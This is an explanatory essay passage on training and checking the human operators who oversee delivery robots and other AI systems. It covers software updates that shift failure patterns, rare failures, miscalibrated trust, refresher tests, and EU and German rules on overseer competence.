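Here are some invented results for 1,000 robot crossings:

| | Old software succeeds | Old software fails |
|---|---|---|
| New software succeeds | 873 | 77 |
| New software fails | 27 | 23 |

The compatibility score is 873 / 900 = 97%, and the failure rate falls from 10% to 5%. But the better software leads to more accidents if an operator who had learned the old software perfectly keeps answering in the same way. She would have approved the 900 crossings the old software could manage and refused the other 100. With the new software, she approves 27 crossings that fail, where before she approved none, and refuses 77 that would succeed.

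Actual compatibility can be much lower than 97%. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. Compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. The increase in training data was extreme, and an ordinary software update would probably preserve more of what had worked.

Updates can also make overseers disagree, even if they passed the same course with full marks. An operator who works through the week after an update will start to notice the new failures, while a colleague returning from holiday will still expect the old ones.

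One response is to change how developers train the software. They can add a penalty for new mistakes:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ (lambda) makes the update more compatible. In the tests, developers could gain some compatibility without losing much accuracy, but high compatibility required a larger loss. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, fitted the penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for certain users. This approach suits a doctor with her own copy of a program better than it suits a fleet, where an update fitted to one operator's experience would also reach everyone else who answers the fleet's requests.

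Release notes written for overseers are a cheaper response. An operator can't tell from "Crossing failures down by half" what she should do differently. From a useful note, she would learn that the robot now misjudges wet metal ramps, that she should refuse them for now, and that she can stop refusing cobbled kerbs. Two short recordings of each would help.

Someone has to discover the new failures on wet ramps first, which is a reason to install the update on only a tenth of the robots to start. An operator who handles 200 crossings a week would then see about 20 by updated robots. At 27 new failures per 1,000 crossings, she would see one roughly every two weeks, too few to learn a pattern from. The company therefore has to collect failures from all its operators and summarize them in a note before it updates the rest of the fleet. Until then, the screen should show which version each robot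 is running.

### Failures too rare for a demonstration

Baemin's robots need human help on about one journey in 125. A trainee who watches 50 randomly chosen journeys has about a 67% chance, or (124/125)⁵⁰, of never seeing a robot that needs help. She would have to watch 373 journeys for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Random demonstrations can even create disagreement. If two trainees watch different sets of 50 journeys, there is a 44% chance that exactly one of them sees a robot get into trouble. That trainee starts work more suspicious than her colleague, although their instruction was the same. The company can avoid this by showing everyone the same recordings.

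Robot trainers can also choose recordings of failures, but trainees may then misjudge how often failures happen. Someone who has just watched ten crashes in 20 recordings may expect trouble everywhere and refuse too often. The lessons in the traffic-light trial addressed this by giving the model's accuracy for each group of photographs along with the examples. A robot trainer could do the same by explaining that wet ramps cause half of the crashes in the session but make up one crossing in 400 on the street.

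Recordings can't include a failure that hasn't happened yet. To anticipate one, an overseer needs some idea of why the system fails. If she knows that a robot judges distance from reflected light, she has a reason to be careful the first time it approaches a mirrored shopfront.

### More trust without better judgement

Training often makes a system look more capable, because trainees see it succeed at things they had doubted. Suppose an operator receives 100 requests, of which 90 are sound and 10 would end badly. Before training she is too suspicious, and afterwards she approves nearly everything:

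| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound requests approved, out of 90 | 75 | 88 |
| Bad requests approved, out of 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Right answers, out of 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Agreement with a similar operator | 70% | 93% |

The last row assumes that the two operators decide independently and share the same two approval rates, one for sound requests and one for bad. Her accuracy and consistency have both improved, but she now lets through eight bad requests instead of five. A company that reported only the last two rows would call the course a success. It needs to report wrong approvals separately, because they can put a robot under a lorry, which is worse than a late delivery.

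In the traffic-light trial, reliance on the model may have grown without a benefit. When Mozannar and colleagues gave participants the lessons and also showed them recommendations during the task, reliance reached 66.5% and accuracy was 79.9%. The 66.5% may be a misprint, since reliance was 21.4% with recommendations alone and the paper doesn't comment on the jump. If it is correct, adding recommendations to the lessons made people press the "Use AI" button far more often without making them significantly more accurate than untrained people.

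Overseers who show good judgement in training may still not pay attention at work, and knowing a system's weak points is little use if they aren't watching it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 while its safety driver was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticized Uber for its poor supervision of drivers and its inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

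Dobbe argues that stricter procedures for operators aren't enough to achieve high levels of safety, and that designers should change the conditions in which people work. One principle he takes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson is that operators should be able to notice and reverse a mistake before it does harm. For example, a robot could pause half a metre into the road so that an operator who approved too quickly has a chance to call it back.

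### What developers know well enough to teach

Cabrera, Perer and Hong, in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), point out that developers have to test their own system repeatedly to work out what it has learned before they can describe its behaviour to users. An engineer can read the rule for kerbs in a hand-written program, but with a trained network she has to try many kerbs and look for a pattern, and she may miss one.

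The software that wrote the traffic-light lessons was built to automate this search. Mozannar and colleagues tested it by planting groups of cases in which a simulated model or person was reliable or unreliable, and measuring how well the software recovered them. On one measure, the adjusted Rand index, 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no better than chance. The software scored 0.02 on road photographs, 0.07 on everyday photographs and 0.17 on exam questions.

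Those are poor scores, though competing methods didn't do much better. The lessons may still have been useful, since a rule can help people even if it doesn't match a weakness exactly. But a company shouldn't treat ten automatically written rules as a complete list of what its robots can't do. An operator who has learned the list may approve other requests more readily, assuming that anything dangerous would be on it.

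Operators can fill some of the gaps. Dobbe notes that they often depart from designers' procedures for good reasons, including first-hand experience that designers lack. If several operators refuse requests at one kind of manhole cover after rain, the company should test that kind of cover before it retrains the operators.

### Several pictures at once

In a mixed fleet, an operator needs more than one picture. Suppose old robots fail at heavy doors and new ones fail on wet ramps. She has to remember that a request will fail if:

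(old robot and heavy door) or (new robot and wet ramp)

This has the same form as the harder of two patterns in the *Beyond Accuracy* experiments, which had two conditions with two features each. Workers scored lower with that pattern than with a single condition, even though they had only one system to learn. An operator who applies what they learned about the old robot to a new one will refuse doors the new robot can open and approve ramps where it slips.

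A company could certify each operator for one type of machine, much as Waymo certifies its agents for types of request. Fewer people would then be available for each type, so requests would wait longer when that group is busy. The company could also show the relevant limits on the screen whenever a request arrives, so operators have less to remember. The results for on-screen recommendations in the two onboarding trials are a reason for caution about that approach. On exam questions, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 69.8% when recommendations were shown without lessons, though chance could explain the difference after correction, and each question took about six seconds longer.

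### Refreshers and tests

Workers in the update experiment eventually learned the new pattern, but only by making mistakes that lost them 16 cents each. Refresher training could let operators make such mistakes in a simulator rather than on a street. None of these trials tested refreshers, so there is no evidence on how often people need them. It seems sensible to hold them after events such as a software update or an operator's return from a long absence, as well as at regular intervals.

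Periodic tests can show which operators need another training session. In a good test, operators would predict whether the robot would succeed at each recorded request and decide whether to approve it. Suppose two operators make the same prediction on 38 of 40 requests but the same approval decision on only 30. They have nearly the same view of the robot's abilities, so their remaining differences probably come from how much risk they accept. Another session about those abilities would waste their time, and the company should clarify its approval criteria instead. If their predictions also differ, they need the training.

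The tests should include new failures and cases that an update has fixed, or they will only confirm that everyone remembers the old version.

An operator also needs a way to respond to cases that her training didn't cover. In most of the systems described so far, she has to approve or refuse, and the software records a guess as if it were a considered answer. Basich and colleagues were investigating additional feedback signals that would let an overseer indicate that she lacks knowledge or confidence. If she could press an "I don't know" button, a senior colleague would answer the request, her guess would stay out of the robot's records, and the company would get a list of topics for the next refresher.

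### What the rules require

Three articles of the European Union's AI Act address overseers' knowledge. Article 4, as adopted in 2024, required companies that supply or use AI systems to take measures to give their staff a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The European Commission proposed weakening this duty in 2025, so companies need to check the amended wording. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

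The duties for high-risk systems aren't in force yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review. Even then, they will have limited reach over the fleets discussed here. The 2024 Act leaves road vehicles mainly to the EU's vehicle-approval rules, so Articles 14 and 26 don't apply to them directly, and it doesn't list ordinary programming as a high-risk use.

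Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes or switch off its driving system. A 2022 ordinance sets qualifications for the job.

These requirements cover competence but don't set a minimum rate at which two overseers must agree, so a company could give every operator the necessary training and still get different answers to the same request. Even competence may be hard to prove. Sterz and colleagues report that critics have called for evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone requires them to. Testing trainees on recorded failures would be a reasonable start.

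The AI Act comes closest to a rule about agreement between overseers in its provisions on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. With some exceptions for police, border and asylum work, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately. The Act doesn't set a minimum rate of agreement between them across matches.
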